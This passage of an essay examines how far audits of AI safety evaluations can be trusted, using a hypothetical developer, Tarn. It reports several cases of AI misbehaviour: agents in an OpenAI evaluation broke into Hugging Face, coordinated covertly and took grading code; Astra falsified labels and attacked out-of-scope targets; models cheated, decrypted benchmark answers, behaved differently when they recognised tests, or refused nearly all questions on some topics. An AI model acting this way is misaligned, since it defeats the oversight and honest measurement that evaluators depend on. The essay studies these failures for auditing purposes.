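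In 2024, this was practical only for small models. South and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and to a small language model based on GPT-2. The language model required a separate proof for every token. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a language model normally, and called them infeasible for large models.

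That judgement was out of date by November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove that a committed model produced a given reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. In the same month, Solberg published Sable, which works on models of about 30 billion parameters. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a leading system from 2024. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

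| System | Model | Proof size | Time to check | Work to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | 388 seconds for one inference |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion (17 billion active per token) | 18.8 MB for a 1,024-token request | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 72 to 94 times the GPU cost of normal use |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one processor core | 92.5 seconds, or 41 to 50 times normal computation |

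At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. An auditor could now afford to check at least a sample of a large model's replies.

The systems differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks as most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't cover the random choices by which models usually select their words. Sable covers the whole reply, including those choices, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. After about 20,000 proofs, someone could reconstruct a secret model, so Solberg recommends the current version of Sable for models whose weights are already public. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*,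 extends the approach to random word choice and to the software companies normally use to serve models, but has demonstrated full proofs only on much smaller models.

Quantisation matters here too, because a proof about a quantised model does not cover the original. FlashProve's test used a four-bit version of Maverick. Sable replaces a model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, and the converted Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. On two standard benchmarks, converted versions of the newer Qwen3 models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the conversion may do little harm overall. But a developer would still have to serve the converted version to its customers, or show separately that the two versions are equally dangerous.

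A proof about a protocol also doesn't guarantee that the software implements it correctly. FlashProve proves its protocol's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and the program that generates the proofs still needs conventional auditing. Competent people still need to read the code, though proof greatly narrows what they have to read.

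Tarn faces a larger difficulty because its test involves a practice computer and a grading script as well as the model's replies. A proof can establish that Tarn-4 would have typed certain commands after seeing certain responses, but not that the practice computer was working properly. Long attempts are also a problem, because FlashProve has handled windows of 1,024 tokens and Sable sequences of up to 16,384, whereas one serious attempt to break into a system may run to hundreds of thousands. An enclave has the advantage that it can run any program, including the practice computer and the grading script.

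*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), which uses proofs to audit lending models, notes that enclaves are faster and simpler to deploy but require trust in a hardware company, while proofs remove that requirement but need more computing and engineering. For a one-off audit of a model like Tarn-4, an enclave seems the better choice today. Proofs look more useful for spot checks after release, when customers want to know whether the model answering them is the one that was tested.

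Their project also shows that a valid proof can be based on bad data. While working with American mortgage records from 2022, they found that a placeholder code was distorting the fairness statistic they wanted to prove. A proof would have confirmed that the distorted figure was calculated correctly. They noticed the problem because the faulty values also disrupted the proving software, and they then published rules for cleaning the data. Auditors can't count on bad data to disrupt the software every time.

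### Runs that nobody reports

An enclave or a proof can confirm everything about a run that Tarn submits, but neither reveals the runs Tarn withholds. If Tarn published only the lowest of its three results, as in the earlier example, a proof of that result would still be valid.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every run is genuine, tests the right model and uses identical settings. Suppose Tarn-4's true success rate is 43 per cent, just over the danger line, and that all 450 attempts in a run are independent and equally difficult. One run would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If Tarn made three runs and published the lowest, the published figure would average about 41 per cent. With 27 runs it would average about 38 per cent, and a model that should have failed would usually pass.

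Something similar happened on a test of quality instead of danger. In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous replies they prefer. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it did not release. Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but many readers missed this, and LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The released model ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

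Comparing hashes would have caught the substitution immediately, because the model Meta released had different weights from the one visitors had voted on. The score was real, and an enclave could have truthfully attested to it, but the conclusion that the released model was among the best on the leaderboard turned out to be wrong. The leaderboard needed a rule that it would list only the model a company actually released, with a hash check to enforce it.

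*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 launch. Hashes would not have revealed that number. Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, the highest score would probably have overstated their quality by about two standard errors. An outsider could count the attempts because every variant had to go through LMArena. If LMArena had published the number with the score, readers could have allowed for it.

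One practical defence is to let someone other than the developer control access to the test. If an outside body holds Tarn's 45 final exercises and never gives Tarn a copy, Tarn can't rehearse on them in private, and the body knows how often Tarn has taken the test. *Attestable Audits* makes this possible by letting the auditor send an encrypted dataset into the enclave without showing it to the developer.

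Even then, Tarn might stop an unfavourable result from reaching the public log. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only block communication, so their guarantee would not cover a cloud operator who cut the connection before publication. Their enclave does publish a signed record when it starts, before it receives a model. If the rules required every start to go in the permanent log, an auditor could look for starts with no matching result and ask what had happened.

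Uddin and colleagues address a related trick, in which a bank chooses the customers on whom its lending model looks fairest. In their design, the bank first commits to its whole set of records, and a random number it doesn't control then determines which records enter the test. They tested the sampling with a fixed, published number, which shows that the calculation works. They have only proposed the safer version, in which the number comes from a public source of randomness after the bank has committed. Tarn's auditor could choose exercises from a large pool in the same way.

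None of this can stop Tarn from testing the model on its own exercises and submitting the model only when Tarn expects it to pass. That is often good practice, because a developer that discovers a danger can fix it before the official test. It becomes misleading if Tarn leaves the danger in place and looks for a test that doesn't reveal it. To tell whether Tarn fixed the danger or hid it, an auditor has to see Tarn's internal results, which requires access to the company and a legal or contractual duty to disclose them.

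### When the test setup is wrong

Several faults found in 2026 were failures of execution, which concern the conditions of a test. The most serious occurred at OpenAI in July, when AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, and METR found less evidence that they wanted to steal the answers.

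OpenAI's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), describes a further intrusion on 19 July. Five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

Comparing hashes of the settings before and after each run would have revealed the changes. A standard attestation might have missed them, because it records the software loaded at launch and the agents made their changes later. Keeping the settings and grading code on a separate machine that the agents could not reach would have been better still. A log of network traffic, with an alarm for any connection between agents, could have exposed the message board much sooner.

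The scores from affected runs could no longer support the conclusions OpenAI had designed the evaluation to reach. Attempts by agents that share their discoveries are not independent, so a thousand successes might reflect one agent's discovery. An agent that has read the grading code may also aim for the score instead of doing the task. Yet the failed process accidentally produced strong evidence about danger, because a break-in at a real company reveals more about a model's ability to attack real companies than a percentage on practice exercises does.

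Which model was involved matters when interpreting such an accident, just as it does for a test score. OpenAI has said that Astra, the model it was then preparing to release, was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face. An outsider could verify this only with reliable records of which model each agent was running. If those records exist, checking them is a straightforward task for process assurance.

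Less dramatic errors are probably more common. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Repeating a sample of the runs from the written protocol could have caught the mistake before publication. OpenAI replaced the original figures and openly recorded the correction in a dated change log. A certificate issued in August for the original scores would also have needed correcting, but few certificates have a change log in which to record corrections.

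In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that it had made an error in setting up the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both compromised. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed the same test every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that, because of the error, GPT-6.2 Astra started with more access to the network than the institute had intended.

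A cryptographic record would not have caught this. An enclave would have hashed the misconfigured network, run the test on it and signed a true statement about the result. According to Constantin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the network's design, but a design review can't catch a later mistake in configuring the system. A simple inspection just before the test would have caught it. A second person would log in with the model's starting account and compare what the account can reach with the specification.

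The models did compromise the network as it stood, and the extra access doesn't change that. If GPT-5.6 Sol began with the same access, the finding that the newer models are far more capable also holds. The institute considers that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". But the test did not prove that the models would have succeeded every time from the intended starting point. If anything, the error made them look more dangerous, so a decision about safeguards based on the results would err towards caution. The crashed attempts in Tarn's test made the model look less dangerous, and an auditor should worry more about errors of that kind.

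Further runs would settle much of the remaining doubt. Constantin puts the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, so twelve new runs on a corrected network would cost around $2,000 in model use. The institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. New runs could use the version OpenAI later released, or an auditor could compare hashes to check whether the two are the same. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but an auditor would also want to know how many runs had started and why any had stopped.

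## Whether a faithfully run test measures safety in use

Suppose Tarn satisfies its auditor on every point so far. An enclave has signed a record of the model, the exercises and the score, someone has inspected the practice systems, and Tarn has published every run. Tarn has then shown that Tarn-4 succeeded in 28 per cent of its attempts, but its claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk could still be false. The exercises may measure the danger poorly (a failure of measurement), or the result may not hold once people use the model (a failure of transfer).

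### What the score stands for

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. A test may cover only part of the property it is meant to measure. Tarn's exercises, for instance, involve breaking into small practice systems but never tricking an employee into giving up a password, which is how many real intrusions begin. A test may also require an unrelated skill, such as writing answers in a strict format, and an otherwise capable model can fail because it lacks that skill.

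Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. A benchmark without such evidence might still be valid, so these figures show how little people know about the validity of benchmarks, not how many are invalid.

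Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning usually did. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly, and some pairs not at all. Desai and colleagues caution that a word like "bias" may cover several different things, so weak agreement doesn't prove that any of the tests is bad. Still, a reader learns little from a certificate that a model "passed a bias evaluation" without knowing which evaluation was used.

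Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, so a company could raise its model's bias score by improving the model's reasoning.

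Faults in the tasks and the grading are easier to demonstrate. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which a model takes actions, such as booking a flight or repairing a program. They wrote an Agentic Benchmark Checklist based on two conditions. A model should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should record a success only if the model completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table lists some of the faults as of 2025.

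| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and an agent that does nothing gets credit for them | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests try too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
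| CVE-Bench, before repair | The grader accepts a trace of one kind of attack as proof that it worked | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench beat an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

CVE-Bench is the closest of these to Tarn's test, because it measures whether agents can exploit real flaws in web software. In one kind of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the database ran it. An agent could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere in its query.

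Most faults in the table make agents look more able than they are. In a danger test, such a fault raises a false alarm, so the developer has every reason to find it. The OSWorld fault, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, is more worrying because it makes agents look less able. Tarn has little incentive to look for a fault that makes its model look safe. If 13 of Tarn's 45 exercises were unsolvable, Tarn-4's 126 successes would have come from 320 attempts at solvable exercises, not 450, and its success rate would be 39 per cent, just short of the danger line.

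### Why weak elicitation helps a model pass

Tarn-4 can solve the exercises it solved in the test, and it might solve some of those it failed if it had different tools, different instructions or more time. The score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Tarn's argument requires a maximum, because Tarn has to show that nobody could get the model above 40 per cent.

Elicitation brings a model's performance in a test closer to what it can do in use. When a company wants to advertise its model's programming skill, it pays engineers to get the best score they can, but in a danger test the same work can only delay the release. Suppose Tarn's protocol calls for two days of work on the prompts, and the engineers put in exactly two days. An auditor can confirm this, but the test will still be easier to pass than it would have been after two months of work.

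A record of how the score changed as the engineers put in more effort would be more informative. If Tarn-4 scored 15 per cent with plain instructions, 22 per cent with a debugger and 28 per cent after the work on prompts, the score was still rising when the engineers stopped, and a more patient attacker might well get past 40. Scores of 27, 28 and 28 per cent at the same stages would be more reassuring, although someone could still discover a method that Tarn never tried.

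*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. An earlier study had tested this with five fixed questions, chosen because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model, and found that the fixed set had understated the ability of some models but worked well for others. They concluded that testers can't know in advance which case applies. Tarn would run the same risk if it reused prompts it had tuned on Tarn-3.

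Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the outside tester Vals AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Those refusals are useful evidence about the public product, but a resulting score near zero would not show what the model could do for someone who got past them. To measure ability, testers need a version without the safeguards, which usually only the developer can supply.

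### The Volkswagen case

A test can measure the right thing, with a sound grader, and still mislead because its subject behaves differently during the test. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the laboratory test for the American limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, which ran each car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, so the extra strain of road driving did not by itself explain the Volkswagens' emissions. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen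 of installing a "defeat device". Software in the cars used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect laboratory tests, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests.

The laboratories had tested the right cars, followed the procedure and reported the true readings, so a better audit of their work would have found nothing. The cheating was exposed by another measurement, taken under conditions that the software didn't recognise. Auditors like fixed, repeatable tests, but these are also easier for software to recognise. In this case, it was easier because every laboratory drove the same standard sequence with the steering wheel held still.

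The comparison with AI is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule to cheat, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone intending it. Its developer may not know whether recognising a test makes the model behave better, worse or no differently.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models can often tell when they are in an evaluation. Li and colleagues asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that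 Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both, from a simulation in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. To make the tests harder to spot, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute copied the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant. When they ran ordinary tasks through the simulation, models could barely distinguish the results from the institute's own real usage, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real usage. Without any prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might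 be in a test in 36 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17 per cent.

More realistic details can therefore fix an unconvincing environment, but some tasks look like tests because companies rarely give models such work. Souly and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour in such a test is still a fair sample if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but warn that a model might hold off on sabotage until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

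The most important question is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in comparable real work. The tests look at how an agent responds to a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in emissions tests than on the road. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The models seem to have been responding to what they inferred the testers wanted.

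*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, that points the other way. In a situation that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it tentative. The result may also fit with OpenAI's finding better than it first appears to, because the added line reveals part of the test's purpose by showing that the testers care about behaviour. Either way, a test that discloses its purpose could make Fable 5.2 look far more honest than it is.

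Developers now openly discuss models' awareness of being tested. In October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. Haiku had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. In June 2026, Anthropic described test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. That same month, Anthropic reported that it had examined the internal workings of Mythos 5 and found that models don't always mention their awareness.

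The figures for Mythos 5.2 are higher still. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts reached the level at which awareness of a test appears to shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema fairly objects that the system card gives hardly any indication of which way the choices went. Without knowing whether awareness made the model look better or worse, a reader can't correct the results for it.

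OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a precise result whose meaning is uncertain. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Chance can't explain the difference. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. More runs of the same task would not have changed that. OpenAI also reports that, when told to, Astra can sometimes evade the systems that monitor it.

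A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look less safe than it is. In simulated hacking challenges run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked internet targets outside the scope of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

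A test of ability can also become invalid if the model recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the model can find such facts on the web, which the benchmark is supposed to measure.

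The closest test to real use is what OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra produce that turn while another model imitated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. A judge shown a real and a simulated version mistook the simulated one for real 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, but the gap between the models remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs. This is much stronger evidence than a staged scenario provides, but the tasks were ordinary work by OpenAI's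 own staff, and OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety among outside customers.

### From the tested model to the whole company

Even if Tarn-4 behaves the same in tests and in use, people may not be using what Tarn tested. An auditor can then be right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

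Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible model and overlooking the others. Tarn may have an internal version of Tarn-4 with fewer restrictions, a preview for selected partners and a variant it trained further for a bank. Each could be more dangerous than the public model. Outsiders often can't test these models even if they know about them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it kept the related Mythos 5 from the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers therefore couldn't evaluate Mythos 5.

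Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Tarn might connect Tarn-4 to a web browser, relax a filter that blocks dangerous replies, or start sending some requests to a cheaper model. Any of these could alter the risk. Routing can also affect test scores. When the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8 per cent of the tasks went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the published score blends the two. That score describes the product fairly well on the day of the test, but it would be out of date as soon as Anthropic changed the rule for switching between the models.

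Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole. An attacker might ask Tarn-4 to write a network scanner in one conversation and a password cracker in another, each with an innocent explanation, and combine them afterwards. A test of single conversations would find nothing wrong. Similarly, if Tarn's model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a separate filter blocks 90 per cent, 1 per cent get through if the failures are independent. If both miss the same cleverly worded requests, 10 per cent get through, and testing each safeguard on its own wouldn't reveal which case applies. But strong controls may also make a system safe even though the model inside it is dangerous, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

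The last error concerns security boundaries. Tarn may protect its public service well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the computers that store Tarn-4's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those safeguards, and Tarn's finding that the public service refuses most harmful requests would no longer matter much. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

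### The Deep Think dispute

A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 shows that it can be hard to say what an evaluation covers. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

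Gallagher gives the critics' side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises. When the group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests that supported the release. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that for seven days Google had been pointing to evaluations of the older model.

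When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, it presented the model as the upgraded core intelligence behind the previous week's Deep Think update. That supports Gallagher's inference and is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first reply, although Google didn't state outright that the two shared the same weights. Gallagher compares the 84.6 per cent with the 31.1 per cent that Gemini 3 Pro had scored without Deep Think. The fairer comparison is with the 45.1 per cent that Google reported in November 2025 for the earlier version of Deep Think, which still leaves a rise of nearly 40 points.

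Comparing hashes would show whether the model was new, but not whether the old evaluations were good enough. If Google had kept the same weights and only changed how the model used its extra thinking time, the hash would match even though the system was far better at hard puzzles. The jump doesn't show that Deep Think was dangerous, because skill at puzzles isn't skill at cyberattacks, but it does look like a "material increase in performance", which called for new tests. Google says it ran some, but without a published account, outsiders couldn't tell which system it had tested, how, or with what results.

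### What a better process standard could require

Defenders of process assurance can fairly reply to much of this that a process standard can cover more than logs and version numbers. It could require Tarn to show that its exercises measure the danger, to document its elicitation, and to test again whenever the system changes. An auditor would then check that Tarn had done the work that measurement and transfer depend on.

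CVE-Bench is the best evidence for the reply. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist while the benchmark was still in development, and the repairs reduced its overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points, a result that cybersecurity experts confirmed. One item on the checklist led them to rehearse the attacks. They noticed that agents always passed one challenge and found an unintended shortcut in the network. A standard could easily require such steps. It could also require every developer to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score, which would have exposed the fault in τ-bench in an afternoon.

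Studies of validity are becoming easier as well. Desai and colleagues released their data so that makers of new benchmarks can run them on some of the same models and see which existing tests they resemble. Li and colleagues want developers to report, alongside the results, how easily models recognise each test. For elicitation, a standard could require developers to report the score after each stage of effort and the time and money spent, and require an outside team to try to beat the developer's score. Such an attempt produces substantive safety evidence, whatever the document requiring it is called.

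Retesting is the easiest requirement to turn into rules. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Tarn's certificate might name the weights, the tools and the version of the filter, and expire if Tarn changed any of them. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a similar specification for continuous auditing. As Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes it, a new assessment starts on a schedule or after an event such as a model update or a drop in performance. Software gathers the evidence, compares it with set thresholds and updates the system's status. Under such a scheme, the Deep Think update would have triggered new tests without anyone deciding whether the improvement was material.

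Somebody still has to choose what to measure and where to set the thresholds. Continuous auditing would repeat Tarn's 45 exercises after every update and faithfully report whether the score had crossed 40 per cent. If the exercises were a poor stand-in for real attacks, the audits would give the same false reassurance more often. The audits would also miss any danger that nobody had thought to measure.

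As with the three experts' memorandum, an auditor can confirm that Tarn carried out a required validity study, but someone who understands cyberattacks has to decide whether the study is convincing. Experts disagree on such judgments. When Bean and colleagues had two reviewers assess the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those reviewers were experts answering fixed questions about published benchmarks. It is harder to judge whether Tarn's exercises capture what a determined attacker could do with Tarn-4. A standard can require Tarn to put that question to independent experts and publish their reasons, including any dissents.

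## How much a verified pass should change belief

Suppose Tarn-4 passes a test, and an independent auditor confirms everything an auditor can about the run: the model's identity, the test's execution and the reporting of the result. How much safer should a customer think the model is after this verified pass?

How much a verified pass should change belief depends partly on how likely Tarn was to run the test faithfully anyway. It also depends on the false-pass rate, the probability that an unsafe model passes a test that its developer ran faithfully. Badly chosen tasks, weak elicitation and a model's awareness that it is being tested can all raise this rate.

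### A worked example

In this example with made-up numbers, 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so the prior chance that a given model is unsafe is 20 per cent. In a faithful run, a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent. In an unfaithful run, where the developer may, for example, have tested the wrong model or left out bad results, safe and unsafe models each pass 90 per cent of the time.

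If 80 per cent of runs are faithful, 752 safe models and 84 unsafe ones pass. A customer who knows only that a model passed should put the chance that it is unsafe at 84 in 836, or 10.0 per cent. If auditors make sure every run is faithful, 760 safe models and 60 unsafe ones pass, and the chance falls to 60 in 820, or 7.3 per cent. The unverified pass already halves the customer's initial estimate, and verification lowers it by another 2.7 percentage points.

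The same calculation works for any numbers. Let *u* be the prior chance that a model is unsafe and *f* the chance of a faithful run. Let *s* and *d* be the chances that a safe and an unsafe model pass a faithful run, and *r* the chance that either passes an unfaithful one. Then:

P(unsafe, given a pass) = *uD* / (*uD* + (1 − *u*)*S*)

where *D* = *fd* + (1 − *f*)*r* is an unsafe model's overall chance of passing, and *S* = *fs* + (1 − *f*)*r* is a safe model's.

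Now suppose the test is bad, and unsafe models pass faithful runs 90 per cent of the time. Making every run faithful lowers the chance that a passing model is unsafe only from 19.3 to 19.1 per cent, because eight more safe models pass while the number of unsafe models that pass stays at 180. The table shows the effect at four false-pass rates.

| False-pass rate | Chance a passing model is unsafe, 80% of runs faithful | Same chance, all runs faithful | Fall, in percentage points |
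|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 0.2 |

Process assurance is therefore most valuable when the test is good. In this example, a better test with no extra auditing (6.5 per cent) would help a customer slightly more than perfect auditing of the original test (7.3 per cent), and both together would help much more (2.6 per cent).

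The example assumes that developers of safe and unsafe models are equally honest and careful, but a developer whose model is about to fail has more reason to cut corners. Suppose runs are faithful for only half of the unsafe models but for 87.5 per cent of the safe ones, which still averages 80 per cent. An unverified pass then leaves a 13.7 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. Verification lowers that chance to the same 7.3 per cent as before, so its value more than doubles. This is a good reason to audit developers who have a lot to lose from a failed test. With the bad test, however, verification still lowers the chance only from 19.3 to 19.1 per cent.

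Nobody knows the false-pass rate of Tarn's exercises, because there is no collection of known unsafe models to test them on. A laboratory could train such models on purpose, but the rate it measured would apply only to models that were unsafe in a similar way.

How much a second test helps depends on whether its mistakes overlap with those of the first. If it has the same 30 per cent false-pass rate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, a model that passes faithful runs of both has a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the same models pass both tests, the chance stays at 7.3 per cent.

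### What a thousand clean trials show

So far, we have treated a model as either safe or unsafe. Some dangers are better described by how often they happen, because a model might behave well in almost every conversation but, very rarely, do something disastrous. Suppose Tarn runs 1,000 realistic customer sessions and Tarn-4 does nothing dangerous in any of them.

Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous failure in one session, and assume that it is the same in every session and that the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p* at 95 per cent confidence, look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

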